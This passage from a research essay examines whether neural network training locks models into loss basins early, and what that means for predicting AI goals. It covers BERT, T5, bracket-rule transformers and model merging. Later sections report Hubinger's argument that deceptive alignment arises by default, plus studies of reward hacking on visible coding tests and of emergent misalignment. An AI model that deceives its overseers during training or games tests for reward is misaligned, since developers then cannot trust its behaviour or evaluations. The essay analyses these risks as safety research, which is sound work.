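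The input (1, −3) shows which cue the model follows, because the first cue points to an output of 1 and the second to −1. During the drift, the model's output on this input falls from 1 to −0.8. If weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step, the output changes sign after about 8,100 steps. The training loss stays practically at zero throughout, and no loss barrier separates the first solution from the last. Doubling the weight decay would halve the delay, much as stronger weight decay made generalization happen earlier in Lin and Wang's experiments. If we look only at the output's sign, the change looks sudden, because the sign changes at the same step for every input on which the cues conflict in this way.

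Real networks may not drift so freely. The noise effect that Di Carlo and colleagues describe could hold a network in place even along a flat valley. Valleys in real networks also curve, which would complicate the missing measurement, the loss along a straight line between checkpoints from before and after a switch in strategy. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, weight decay moves a run from near (10, 0.1) to near (1, 1) along the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, but the loss at the midpoint of the straight line between those two points is about 4.1. If the loss stayed flat along the line between the checkpoints, that would show that the strategy had changed inside one basin. A barrier would be harder to interpret, because the run could have followed a curved valley around it.

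## Does the pattern hold beyond BERT?

The evidence that separate basins can hold different strategies comes mainly from 100 copies of one BERT model fine-tuned on one task. To know how general this finding is, we need to know whether runs of other models from a shared start end in one basin or several, and whether different seeds also lead them to different rules. There is a fair amount of evidence on each question, but very little of it covers both questions in the same model.

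### Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint

For image classifiers, a shared pretrained start usually leads to a shared basin. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned separate copies of a classifier pretrained on ImageNet on other kinds of image, including chest X-rays and hand-drawn sketches. They found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned for the same task, but a clear barrier between two networks trained for that task from random weights, even when both started from the same weights. We can view this as instability analysis in which the copies separate at the end of pretraining and then switch to a new task.

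The fine-tuned copies were also closer together, but distance doesn't fully explain the result. On photographs, clip art and sketches, networks trained from random weights were roughly four times as far apart as fine-tuned ones. On chest X-rays they were only 1.3 times as far apart, yet a barrier still separated the networks trained from random weights. The internal representations differed much more. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two networks fine-tuned on X-rays scored 0.82 in an early block of layers, while two trained from random weights scored below 0.01.

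Neyshabur and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could start from an earlier ImageNet checkpoint without losing accuracy on the new task. How early the checkpoint could be depended on when the pretraining run entered its final basin. In their experiments, two fine-tuned copies made similar mistakes, but those comparisons used in-domain images, so they provide little evidence about which cue each copy would follow if the cues conflicted.

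The closest comparison with BERT comes from *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2022). They fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5, a language model that writes its answers as text, on MNLI and on a reading-comprehension task. Pairs trained on the data in different orders were well connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps. Adding different random noise to each copy's pretrained weights before fine-tuning generally made no difference. Copies trained on separate halves of MNLI were also connected, whereas most of the deeper image classifiers that Hepburn and colleagues trained from scratch were not connected after the same kind of split.

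The T5 runs therefore did not split into different basins on the task where the BERT runs did, possibly because T5 needs no new classifier head. BERT's random head seems to have been an important cause of the split. The T5 results with adapters, small new modules inserted into an otherwise frozen model, fit this explanation. Performance dropped only slightly between two sets of adapters trained with different data orders, but significantly between sets trained from different random starting values. Qin and colleagues suggest that tuning more weights improves connectivity, and adapter tuning changes only about 2% as many weights as full fine-tuning. But separately initialized adapters also share no training history, which could be enough to separate the runs.

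The T5 experiments used few models, and each result is an average over three repetitions. If T5 split as BERT did, with 12 models in every 100 in a smaller basin, a random pair would have one model in each basin about 21% of the time, and there would be about a 49% chance that none of three pairs did. A split that large is unlikely because several experiments on MNLI gave the same result. But a basin as rare as the one behind the CoLA outlier, one model in 48, could easily have gone unnoticed.

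### Does fine-tuning settle when pretraining lasts longer?

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post by Robert Kirk on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, offers an explanation for why some models split and others do not. Kirk proposes that the outcome of fine-tuning depends on the seed when pretraining stops well short of convergence, the point where more training would hardly improve the model. A pretrained model has many features that could be useful for a new task, and many combinations of them would do equally well on the training data. With enough pretraining, Kirk suggests, one set of features stands out as the most predictive, and every fine-tuning run uses it.

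On this account, BERT's training stopped too early, while T5 and RoBERTa trained for much longer. When Kirk wrote, the largest language models had seen their training data only once, so he expected them to behave like BERT. He also expected fine-tuning to be more consistent for Chinchilla and LLaMA, which trained on a lot of data for their size, than for GPT-3 and PaLM. He wrote the post in about two hours and says that experiments could test the hypothesis.

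Some of the evidence he started from supports it. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa from checkpoints at different stages of pretraining, and later checkpoints were more likely to produce linearly connected pairs. (Kirk found their paper less convincing than the others because he thought each experiment used a single pair of models, but they report three repetitions.)

The other evidence is weaker. Kirk takes the RoBERTa models in Juneja and colleagues' study to be linearly connected, but the gaps between them were about as large as BERT's. They differed from the BERT models only in not forming clusters. Kirk also cites a project on summarizing text, where developers trained each reward model (a model that scores summaries) with 3 to 10 seeds and got better results by keeping the best one. This shows that quality varied between seeds, but the reward models could still all have been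 in one basin, since picking the best of several noisy results always gives some improvement. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Kwok and colleagues did the most direct test, using fine-tuning runs that started from several checkpoints of the same pretraining run. They again changed one copy's weights once.

The pattern also held for ResNet-50 image classifiers pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and for those trained in the reverse order. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining produced barriers similar to those in training from scratch. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, a change of up to 1% of the starting scale produced a loss barrier of at most 0.01.

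The copies still moved apart. After a change of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they ended up 39.4 units apart. A change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. So the final weights were very sensitive to a tiny disturbance, even though the basin they reached was not.

The results for language models were different. MultiBERT is a set of BERT pretraining runs with different seeds and published checkpoints. Kwok and colleagues started fine-tuning from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps, the last being the end of pretraining. More pretraining did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable. On two of the five tasks, QNLI and RTE, the final checkpoint had the largest barriers. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. In RTE, a small dataset, it judges whether one text implies another.

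They found the same with OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, which they fine-tuned on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They compared checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and later checkpoints led to higher barriers. By the last checkpoint, the model had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, so too little pretraining is unlikely to explain the instability. MultiBERT also fits poorly with Kirk's explanation, because it was trained on about 100 passes through its data.

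Kwok and colleagues speculate that a model may overfit to its pretraining data and become brittle when fine-tuned. They point out that the final MultiBERT checkpoint had the lowest accuracy on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning:

| Pretraining steps | QNLI before fine-tuning | QNLI after | RTE before fine-tuning | RTE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 54% | 84% | 53% | 64% |
| 200,000 | 52% | 89% | 53% | 64% |
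| 2,000,000 | 44% | 91% | 47% | 66% |

I don't think the accuracies before fine-tuning support this explanation. Both tasks have two answers, so guessing scores about 50%. The cross-entropy before fine-tuning was between 0.70 and 0.75 in every case, and a model that gives both answers equal probability scores 0.69. The models were in effect guessing, presumably because their classifier heads were still untrained. Differences between their guesses therefore reveal little about the effects of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint had the best accuracy on all five tasks. It could still be more brittle, but the cause remains unknown.

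One vision transformer in the same study had trained on a second, smaller set of ImageNet pictures after its main pretraining. Its barriers were about ten times higher than those of the same design without this extra stage. Kwok and colleagues count this as evidence that extended pretraining reduces stability, but the cause could equally be the extra stage's narrower data or its learning rate, which they did not know.

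The simple version of Kirk's hypothesis looks wrong. A pretrained start is much more stable than a random one, but beyond some point more pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable, depending on the task. The experiments do not settle his larger claim. They measured how large a single disturbance the models could withstand, with only two runs per setting. They did not test how often ordinary seeds end in different basins or whether the resulting models follow different rules.

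One part of the pattern from image classifiers carried over. In every language model and vision transformer that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned, a change early in fine-tuning produced a higher barrier than the same change later. So fine-tuning also seems to have an early sensitive period, even though it starts from a network that already committed to a loss basin during pretraining.

### Evidence from merged models

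Developers often merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights, which gives them a single model with several skills at no extra running cost. This would fail badly if fine-tuned models usually had high barriers between them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe it as a key insight that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to share a basin. They give a simple bound for the average of two such models:

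L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½·[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (M/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where M is the largest curvature of the loss. Fine-tuning moves the weights a short way, so the right-hand side should be small. The bound is cautious, because only downward curvature between the two models can push the midpoint above the average of the ends. It also gives no guarantee in practice unless someone knows M, and the BERT models show that a short fine-tuning run can produce a barrier.

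Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured barriers between much larger fine-tuned models. They used Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights and trained a separate "expert" for each of five areas: mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual ability and safety. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. BA had rank at most 16, which restricts how the model can change.

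For each expert, they found the step where its loss on held-out data was lowest, then kept training for up to five times as long. The average barrier between pairs of experts grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. They conclude that the low-rank restriction keeps the experts in the basin of the pretrained model. This is plausible, but they did not fine-tune all the weights for comparison, so the restriction may not be the reason.

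The figure of 0.35 is also hard to interpret. Kozodoi and colleagues subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses, which can give a positive barrier even when the loss never rises above the higher endpoint. Experts on different subjects may have very different losses on the same data, so the true barriers may be lower than reported. Each expert was also trained on different data, so the result doesn't show what would happen with different seeds on one task.

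Checkpoints from a single pretraining run can be connected too. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) interpolated between checkpoints of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-weight language model, taken 500 steps apart late in training. The loss was clearly lower at the midpoint than at either end. They explain this by describing the loss surface as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. If the loss across the valley is ½hx², and the run bounces from x = s to x = −s, both checkpoints are ½hs² above the floor, while their average is on it.

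This shows that a run's later steps can stay within one low-loss region over short stretches. It doesn't show that two copies given different data would stay together, because all the checkpoints come from one run. It also doesn't show that the whole late part of the run lies in one basin, because a straight low-loss line can connect each checkpoint to the next even if none connects the first to the last.

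### What can successful averaging show about strategy?

Linearly connected models can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. The larger BERT basin alone contained most of the variation in lexical-overlap accuracy among the 100 models. Kirk treats a training process as roughly independent of the seed if it always produces linearly connected models, which goes too far if it means that those models behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

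Averaging can succeed even when models use different cues. In the linear model with two cues, the average of the two single-cue solutions is (0.5, 0.5), which also has zero training loss. But the average behaves differently from both solutions on the input (1, −1), where they output 1 and −1 and it outputs 0.

Merging is meant to combine experts with different skills, so its success is little evidence that the experts shared one strategy. It can also preserve some behaviours and lose others. When Kozodoi and colleagues took the plain average of all five experts, accuracy in the four areas other than safety had fallen 14 to 23 percentage points from its best by the longest training time. With the 4-billion-weight model, the average refused 25.5% of harmful requests when the experts were at their best individual checkpoints, and 6% when they had trained five times as long. A merging method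 that first removes small and conflicting weight changes reached 68.5%. The barriers were measured only between pairs of experts, and the average of all five lies on none of the lines between them, but the drop shows that modest pairwise barriers do not guarantee that a behaviour survives merging.

Successful averaging is still evidence that the models' weights are compatible on the tested data. It also makes it less likely that the models process that data very differently. On data where the candidate rules make different predictions, one has to test the original models and their average directly.

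### Do different seeds learn different rules?

They often do in small transformers, and the differences can be much larger than among the BERT models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 of them, with 53,000 to 153,000 weights, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

- Under the equal-count rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
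- Under the nested rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from left to right.

Every training string obeyed both the equal-count rule and the nested rule, or neither. The diagnostic strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not nested. All 270 models scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. On the diagnostic strings, 66 followed the equal-count rule every time, and 28 followed the nested rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 followed a cruder rule, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule would have given many wrong answers on ordinary strings, so these 18 models could not have been using it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the cruder rule was left over from an earlier stage of training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

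Much of this variation came from the training settings. Models with one layer never learned the nested rule, and most models with two layers tended towards it. But the 15 models trained with each combination of settings, from five sets of starting weights and three data orders, could also differ greatly. The starting weights and the data order mattered about equally. Changing just one of them shifted accuracy on the diagnostic strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case.

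Li and colleagues describe following a rule as all-or-nothing, which fits some of their models better than others. The three-layer models' scores were widely spread, and only 53% of all the models settled at a score of at most 20% or at least 80% on the diagnostic strings before training ended. A second set of 79 models gives a cleaner comparison because they shared a design and differed essentially only in their seeds. These models learned to turn statements into questions, the task from *Sometimes I am a Tree*, and also split into a group that mostly used the linear rule and a group that mostly used the hierarchical one.

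The two kinds of bracket model also differed internally, even on ordinary strings. Some had attention heads that marked the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the diagnostic strings, as the nested rule requires. However, forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly made models with one common type of these heads follow the nested rule more closely, so the heads did not always produce that behaviour.

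In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, using many more seeds per setting. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each model size, and at many sizes the distribution of accuracy across seeds had two peaks, one for runs that had learned to add longer numbers and one for runs that had not. A developer who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in accuracy even though the share of successful runs changed gradually.

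They also found two peaks in question formation. With 80 seeds and training data that mostly favoured the hierarchical rule, models with three layers clustered around 70% on the diagnostic sentences. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Each larger model applied one rule more consistently, but which rule it applied varied more between seeds.

A test with larger language models showed the opposite trend. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model scored near zero with some seeds because it did not answer in the required format, while with others it scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model scored about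 25% or higher with every seed.

Larger models may still differ in the rules they learn. The two peaks here came from some runs learning an answer format and others failing to, whereas both groups in question formation had mastered the training task. The replaced layers are also a small part of the model, and the rest came from a single pretraining run. The number of seeds for the larger model is unclear, because the main text gives 80 and the appendix gives 20. With 20 seeds, a failure that affects one run in 20 would go unseen about 36% of the time.

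The low and high peaks might correspond to separate basins, but neither study measured barriers, so neither supports that conclusion. Measuring barriers between random pairs of networks would not help much, because networks with different starting weights usually have barriers between them regardless of what they have learned.

The bracket models allow a fairer test. Li and colleagues have published all 270, which include 90 groups of three that share their starting weights and differ only in data order. One could measure the barriers within each group and check whether they are lower between models with the same rule. Finding out when the rule becomes fixed would also require copying some of these networks at later steps and checking whether the copies begin to agree on the diagnostic strings at the same point as the barrier disappears.

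### How large are the models in branching experiments?

The largest language model in a published branching experiment seems to be OLMo-1B, but its copies separated only when fine-tuning began. The closest experiments on pretraining used much smaller models. Liu and colleagues, for instance, made single changes to a model with 77 million weights and did not look for barriers. Recent work closer to Frankle and colleagues' original design, such as Di Carlo and colleagues', has used only image classifiers.

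Other kinds of evidence come from larger models. Li and Shen found low-loss lines between independently pretrained models with about 7 billion weights after transforming the models to match, and Zhou and colleagues improved the performance of a 12-billion-weight model by combining checkpoints from its pretraining run. These results make it less likely that the loss landscape of large models is completely different from that of smaller ones. They cannot show when a pretraining run commits to a basin, because neither group copied a run partway through and trained the copies on different data.

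The compute required for that experiment is an obstacle. If a large model committed as early as ResNet-20, 3% of the way through training, finishing two copies from that point would take almost as much compute as two full pretraining runs. Copies made near the end would need little further training, but they would reveal little about early commitment. Training the copies only briefly before checking for a barrier would take less compute. In ResNet-20, the barrier between copies that separated early appeared well before training ended, so short runs might detect the least stable period. They could miss barriers that form later, and they could not show which rules the finished models would follow.

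## What does early lock-in imply for predicting and shaping the goals of AI systems?

If early training determines how an AI system generalizes, developers could inspect a partly trained model and correct it before the outcome became fixed. If later training can overturn early structure, passing that inspection would be much weaker evidence of how the final model generalizes. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) sets out what each possibility would mean for AI safety. It defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process and training dynamics.

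Path dependence is defined by behaviour, so early commitment to a basin does not by itself imply it. For example, the weights of the two-weight network f(x) = abx can end on either of two branches, depending on where they start, but the network computes the same function on both.

### Claims that may come apart

Hebbar and Hubinger describe path dependence as a group of claims that they suspect, but do not prove, are correlated. The table compares six of these claims with the closest evidence from basin experiments.

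| Claim | Closest evidence | What the experiments leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with different seeds produce different models | The 100 BERT copies and the bracket models | Large models with separate pretraining runs |
| The differences form a few distinct clusters | The BERT basins on MNLI | Why RoBERTa showed no such clusters |
| A model enters a cluster early and stays there | Single weight changes stop altering the basin | Whether behaviour is equally stable |
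| The half-trained model predicts the final one | BERT models near a cluster's centre stayed there on QQP | Prediction of a rule, not only of a basin |
| Early interventions change the final model | Tiny early changes alter the basin | Whether anyone can steer the change |
| Early circuits survive to the end | Leading directions in the weight matrices settle early | The fate of any particular circuit |

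If the claim about staying in a cluster is right, the effect of a small change to the weights should either fade almost completely or move the model permanently into another cluster. Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned image classifiers fit this only partly. After small changes, the copies stayed in the same basin but still finished far apart, so the effect did not fade from the weights. It may have faded from the models' behaviour, but loss barriers can't show that.

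Hebbar and Hubinger also ask whether there is a "closed form" for which models training is likely to produce. If there is, a researcher could tell which of two possible final models is more likely by inspecting them, for instance by counting the parts of each. Otherwise, the researcher would have to trace the order in which training builds each part. Basin experiments provide almost no evidence about whether such a closed form exists.

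### What would follow

If training is highly path-dependent, properties that a model acquires early tend to persist. A developer with an honesty test that works only on fairly simple models could use it early in training and have some confidence that the result would still hold after the model became too complex for the test. A little adversarial training or human feedback at the right time could also have a lasting effect.

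The drawback is that laboratories with slightly different methods could end up with models that have different goals. Hebbar and Hubinger think alignment is probably more sensitive to such details than capability is. If so, a laboratory that imperfectly copied a safe training method could get an equally capable but misaligned model, with no obvious sign of the problem.

If path dependence is low, similar training processes produce much the same model, so evidence from one laboratory applies to others. But early checks become less useful. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a case where a safety property seems stable until a new component appears late in training and destroys the component that the property depended on. Developers would then do better to change what training favours overall, for example by penalizing large circuits. That approach is harder if path dependence is high, because training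 may never reach the solution that the penalty favours.

Early commitment to a basin doesn't show which of these situations we are in. In Lin and Wang's grokking runs, the final basin was largely settled while the network still behaved as if it had only memorized the training data. An early check is reliable only if the property it measures persists through the rest of training.

### The case for deceptive alignment

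A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only to serve some other aim, for example to keep that aim intact until the model can act on it. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome under both high and low path dependence. He assumes training is demanding enough that every successful model fully understands what its developers want. An aligned model and a deceptive one then behave identically in training, so he asks which one gradient descent tends to find.

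Under high path dependence, he compares the routes to each kind of model:

1. The model first learns rough proxies for its task. In a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, it may learn to go right.
2. It also learns about the world, eventually including the training process. It now has more information about what its developers want than its proxies capture.
3. Training could close this gap by perfecting the proxies, but each refinement brings a smaller gain. It could also replace them with a pointer to whatever the developers want, but getting the pointer exactly right takes many steps too.
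4. A shorter route is to turn the proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants coins for ever has a reason to do whatever training rewards now, in order to get coins later.

After the last step, every such goal leads to the same training performance, so gradient descent doesn't push the model toward a different one, apart from the effects of regularization such as weight decay. A proxy from early training has then "crystallized" into a permanent goal.

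Under low path dependence, the course of training has little effect on the final model, so Hubinger compares the finished models by simplicity and speed. A deceptive model can be simpler because it can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas an aligned model has to specify a complicated one. The deceptive model is at a disadvantage on speed because it needs extra computation to work out how to behave. He doubts this will be decisive, because a strong preference for fast models seems to harm generalization.

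Basin experiments support one premise of the high-path argument, that early events can have lasting effects. They don't show that extending a proxy into a long-term goal is a small change to the weights. Crystallization also works differently from confinement by a loss barrier. In crystallization, the goal persists because the loss gradient no longer changes it, as when a network is on a flat valley floor. Noise or weight decay could still move the network along that floor, so being locked into a basin would not necessarily preserve the goal.

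Hubinger cited the 100 BERT copies as evidence for high path dependence, along with reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail depending on the seed. These results show variance between finished models, but not when the differences arose or whether they could have been predicted. For low path dependence, he cited grokking and a comparison of gradient descent with random sampling of weights, which found that the two methods produce particular solutions with similar probabilities. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

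Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* that arguments about the path training takes may be irrelevant if SGD favours or disfavours deceptive models in a direct comparison with the alternatives. If the path does matter, early inspection has an advantage, because a model that has only proxy goals is not yet trying to hide anything. Hubinger therefore recommends using interpretability tools at that stage to prevent deception, instead of trying to remove it afterwards.

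### Does path dependence belong to machine learning as a whole?

Hebbar and Hubinger speculate that there may be a "general factor" of path dependence across tasks and architectures. One commenter on their post offers induction heads as evidence against high path dependence. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word after it will come next. Language models of many sizes form them suddenly, at around the same point in training, although the commenter adds that the timing is sensitive to how the model represents word positions.

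This is good evidence that runs converge on some circuits. But induction heads greatly improve prediction, so every run is under strong pressure to form them. Rules that agree on all the training data predict it equally well, so this pressure doesn't favour one over another. Another commenter suggests that path dependence may be low for loss but moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours, which fits the BERT and bracket models well.

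A different objection is that some training processes are path dependent and others may not be, so it makes little sense to ask whether we live in a "world" of high path dependence. Developers could therefore choose a process partly for how path dependent it is. Someone replying in the same discussion agrees, and the basin experiments support the idea. A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network made ResNet-20 more stable, and training BERT's classifier head first largely removed the clusters.

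The answer can also differ between behaviours of one model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The model reasoned in Greek every time with all three seeds, but it failed to give its answer in the requested form between 3% and 41% of the time, depending on the seed.

The commenters also disagree about what should count as path dependence. One describes a wide network with 500 neurons per layer, trained on toy data. Applying an L1 penalty (which pushes weights towards zero) for only the first 100 steps gave it a different decision boundary, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The reply is that this shouldn't count if almost every ordinary run ends in the same place. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but a process can be consistent between seeds and still be easy to steer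 deliberately, so low variance between runs does not show that early interventions are useless.

### How much does alignment-relevant behaviour vary between seeds?

Training runs that differ only in their random seed sometimes turn out very differently. *HACKTRACE* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems. It was shown one test for each problem, and the others were hidden. It earned reward for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for long code.

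After 120 steps, seven of ten runs of the basic recipe were hacking, meaning that their pass rate was over 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the hidden ones. Two had collapsed and passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. Only one worked without hacking. With so few runs, the true rate of hacking could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Still, a developer who ran the recipe once could have seen any of these three outcomes, and each would have given a very different impression of it.

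Ordinary performance scores can hide this kind of variation. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the coding scores of 32-billion-weight models trained by reinforcement learning had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points across three seeds. This is a loose comparison because the models and recipes differ. *Why2Speak* (2026) provides a closer one. It measured how far a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning, and three seeds of one recipe gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. That spread is wider than the average difference between the two reward schemes it compared.

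Reinforcement learning has a source of path dependence that the basin experiments lack, because the model generates its own training examples. Suppose a reward hack appears by chance once in 1,000 attempts. About 37% of runs will not produce it in their first 1,000 attempts, so training cannot reinforce it during that period, while other runs may already be producing it more often. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expects this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems. A network's stability to a reshuffled data order is weak evidence about this feedback.

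Seeds also matter in supervised fine-tuning, though probably less than a count of significant results suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, which can make a model express harmful views on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, using two seeds. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Llama-3.1-70B was one of those three. Its difference on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Only the larger difference was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction.

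Early checks can miss misalignment that becomes detectable only later in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40, when it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. With Qwen3-235B, the last such checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. All four runs ended up misaligned. Some of the delay may arise only because tests can miss small effects, but a developer who relied on the early checkpoints would have been falsely reassured.

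Later training can also reverse the change. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 200 benign samples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. This is evidence against a strong form of behavioural lock-in, although the fine-tuning may have suppressed the behaviour without removing whatever produced it.

The most direct test of an early intervention gave a mixed result. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways if it later learned to hack. Before reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked. The model described hacking favourably, even under adversarial prompts and in debates.

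The model was then trained on coding problems with exploitable tests. On an average of ten measures of misalignment, its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The two ranges don't overlap, so the effect is larger than the variation between seeds, but it is in the wrong direction, toward more misalignment. The model with the documents also learned to hack the tests sooner, so it spent more of its training hacking, which could explain part of the gap.

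In a control experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and the models that learned to hack adopted those stances. They conclude that such training can steer later generalization by adding a new association, but does not easily override an existing one. Early intervention clearly influenced the outcome here, but its effect was hard to predict because a wide range of behavioural tests halfway through had suggested the opposite.

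### Would gradient descent overwrite early structure?

Evolution is the usual example of an optimizer whose early products persist. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a published conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that evolution had to fit the brain's innate wiring into about 7.5 megabytes of genome. It worked one random mutation at a time, building each new piece from existing ones. He gives empathy as an example. Our ancestors already predicted other people by imagining themselves in those people's place, so a small addition that made our ancestors feel what they imagined was an easy way to make them better at winning favours.

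Gradient descent has no such bottleneck. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasizes that gradient descent calculates an adjustment to every one of a model's billions of parameters for each batch of text. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* concludes that gradient descent should be much more efficient than breeding at removing unwanted behaviour. In the conversation, Yudkowsky likewise expects training to remove internal tendencies that work against the training objective.

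Yudkowsky's claim applies only if the tendency shows up in the training environment. A proxy that agrees with the intended goal on all the training data doesn't increase the training loss, so gradient descent doesn't select against it. He is also mainly arguing that AI systems won't acquire humanlike values, which is a different question from whether their own early structure survives.

Updating every weight together is compatible with a strong dependence on history, because each update depends on the weights' current values. Take the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both cues always equal the target. With a squared loss, both weights receive an update proportional to the same remaining error,

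1 − w₁ − w₂.

Suppose only the first cue is available at the start of training and w₁ grows from 0 to 0.8 before the second cue appears. Gradient descent then divides the remaining error of 0.2 equally between the weights, and the model ends at (0.9, 0.1). If the cues had appeared in the opposite order, it would have ended at (0.1, 0.9). On the input (1, −1), the first model outputs 0.8 and the second outputs −0.8. The early difference lasted even though gradient descent updated both weights together once both cues were available. The two solutions also share a basin, because every model on the line between them has zero training loss.

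Weight decay changes the result. If it shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step, the difference between the weights halves about every 6,900 steps, and the model drifts towards relying on both cues equally. So in this model, whether early structure survives depends on whether anything in training acts on it, not on how many weights change at once.

Early learning can also keep alternatives from developing. *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (2021) describes two datasets that are equally easy to represent, but one is much harder for SGD to learn because SGD settles on a strong simple classifier and then has difficulty leaving it. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* similarly describes SGD as a greedy search that moves towards incremental improvements.

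The contrast with evolution may be too sharp. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, notes that under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait from natural selection follows the gradient of fitness. *Selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution* suggests that evolution tends to keep a few highly optimized core processes and add regulation on top, and draws a partial parallel with the loss landscape of neural networks. Similarly, in Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT model, heads that detect shared words supported the heads that handle grammar.

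### From a basin to a goal

To infer fixed goals from early lock-in, one has to assume that the loss basin determines a model's strategy and that the strategy reveals its goal. The evidence for even the first assumption is limited, because most of the variation in the BERT models' use of word overlap was within one basin.

A network could also replace an early circuit with another along a low-loss path without leaving its basin. ResNet-20 copies in the same basin finish far apart in weight space, and the way they learn from each example keeps changing after the basin is settled. It is also possible for the same circuit to survive in several basins. The early layers of BERT models that did well on HANS were largely interchangeable with those of models that did badly, so both groups may share a circuit in those layers.

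The basin experiments measured how models label images and sentences, so they offer no evidence about the link between strategy and goal. In the conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky gives a useful sign of goal-directedness, which is that a system reaches similar outcomes from many different starting points, in a way that would be unlikely by chance. Testing for that requires varied situations in which the system can act, so a preference for one cue over another on HANS is far from enough. Deceptive alignment is even harder to test for, because a model that recognizes the test can behave as its developers want.

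Reward hacking would be a practical behaviour to study next, since it is easy to measure and varies between seeds. Researchers could copy a run like those in *HACKTRACE* at several steps, let each copy generate its own data, and record whether the copies end up in the same category. Given the 7–2–1 split, two independent runs would match about 54% of the time. A much higher match rate among copies made at step 30, before the hacking was visible, would show that early training had largely settled an alignment-relevant behaviour. Measuring the loss barriers between the same copies would show whether the behaviour and the basin become fixed at the same time.
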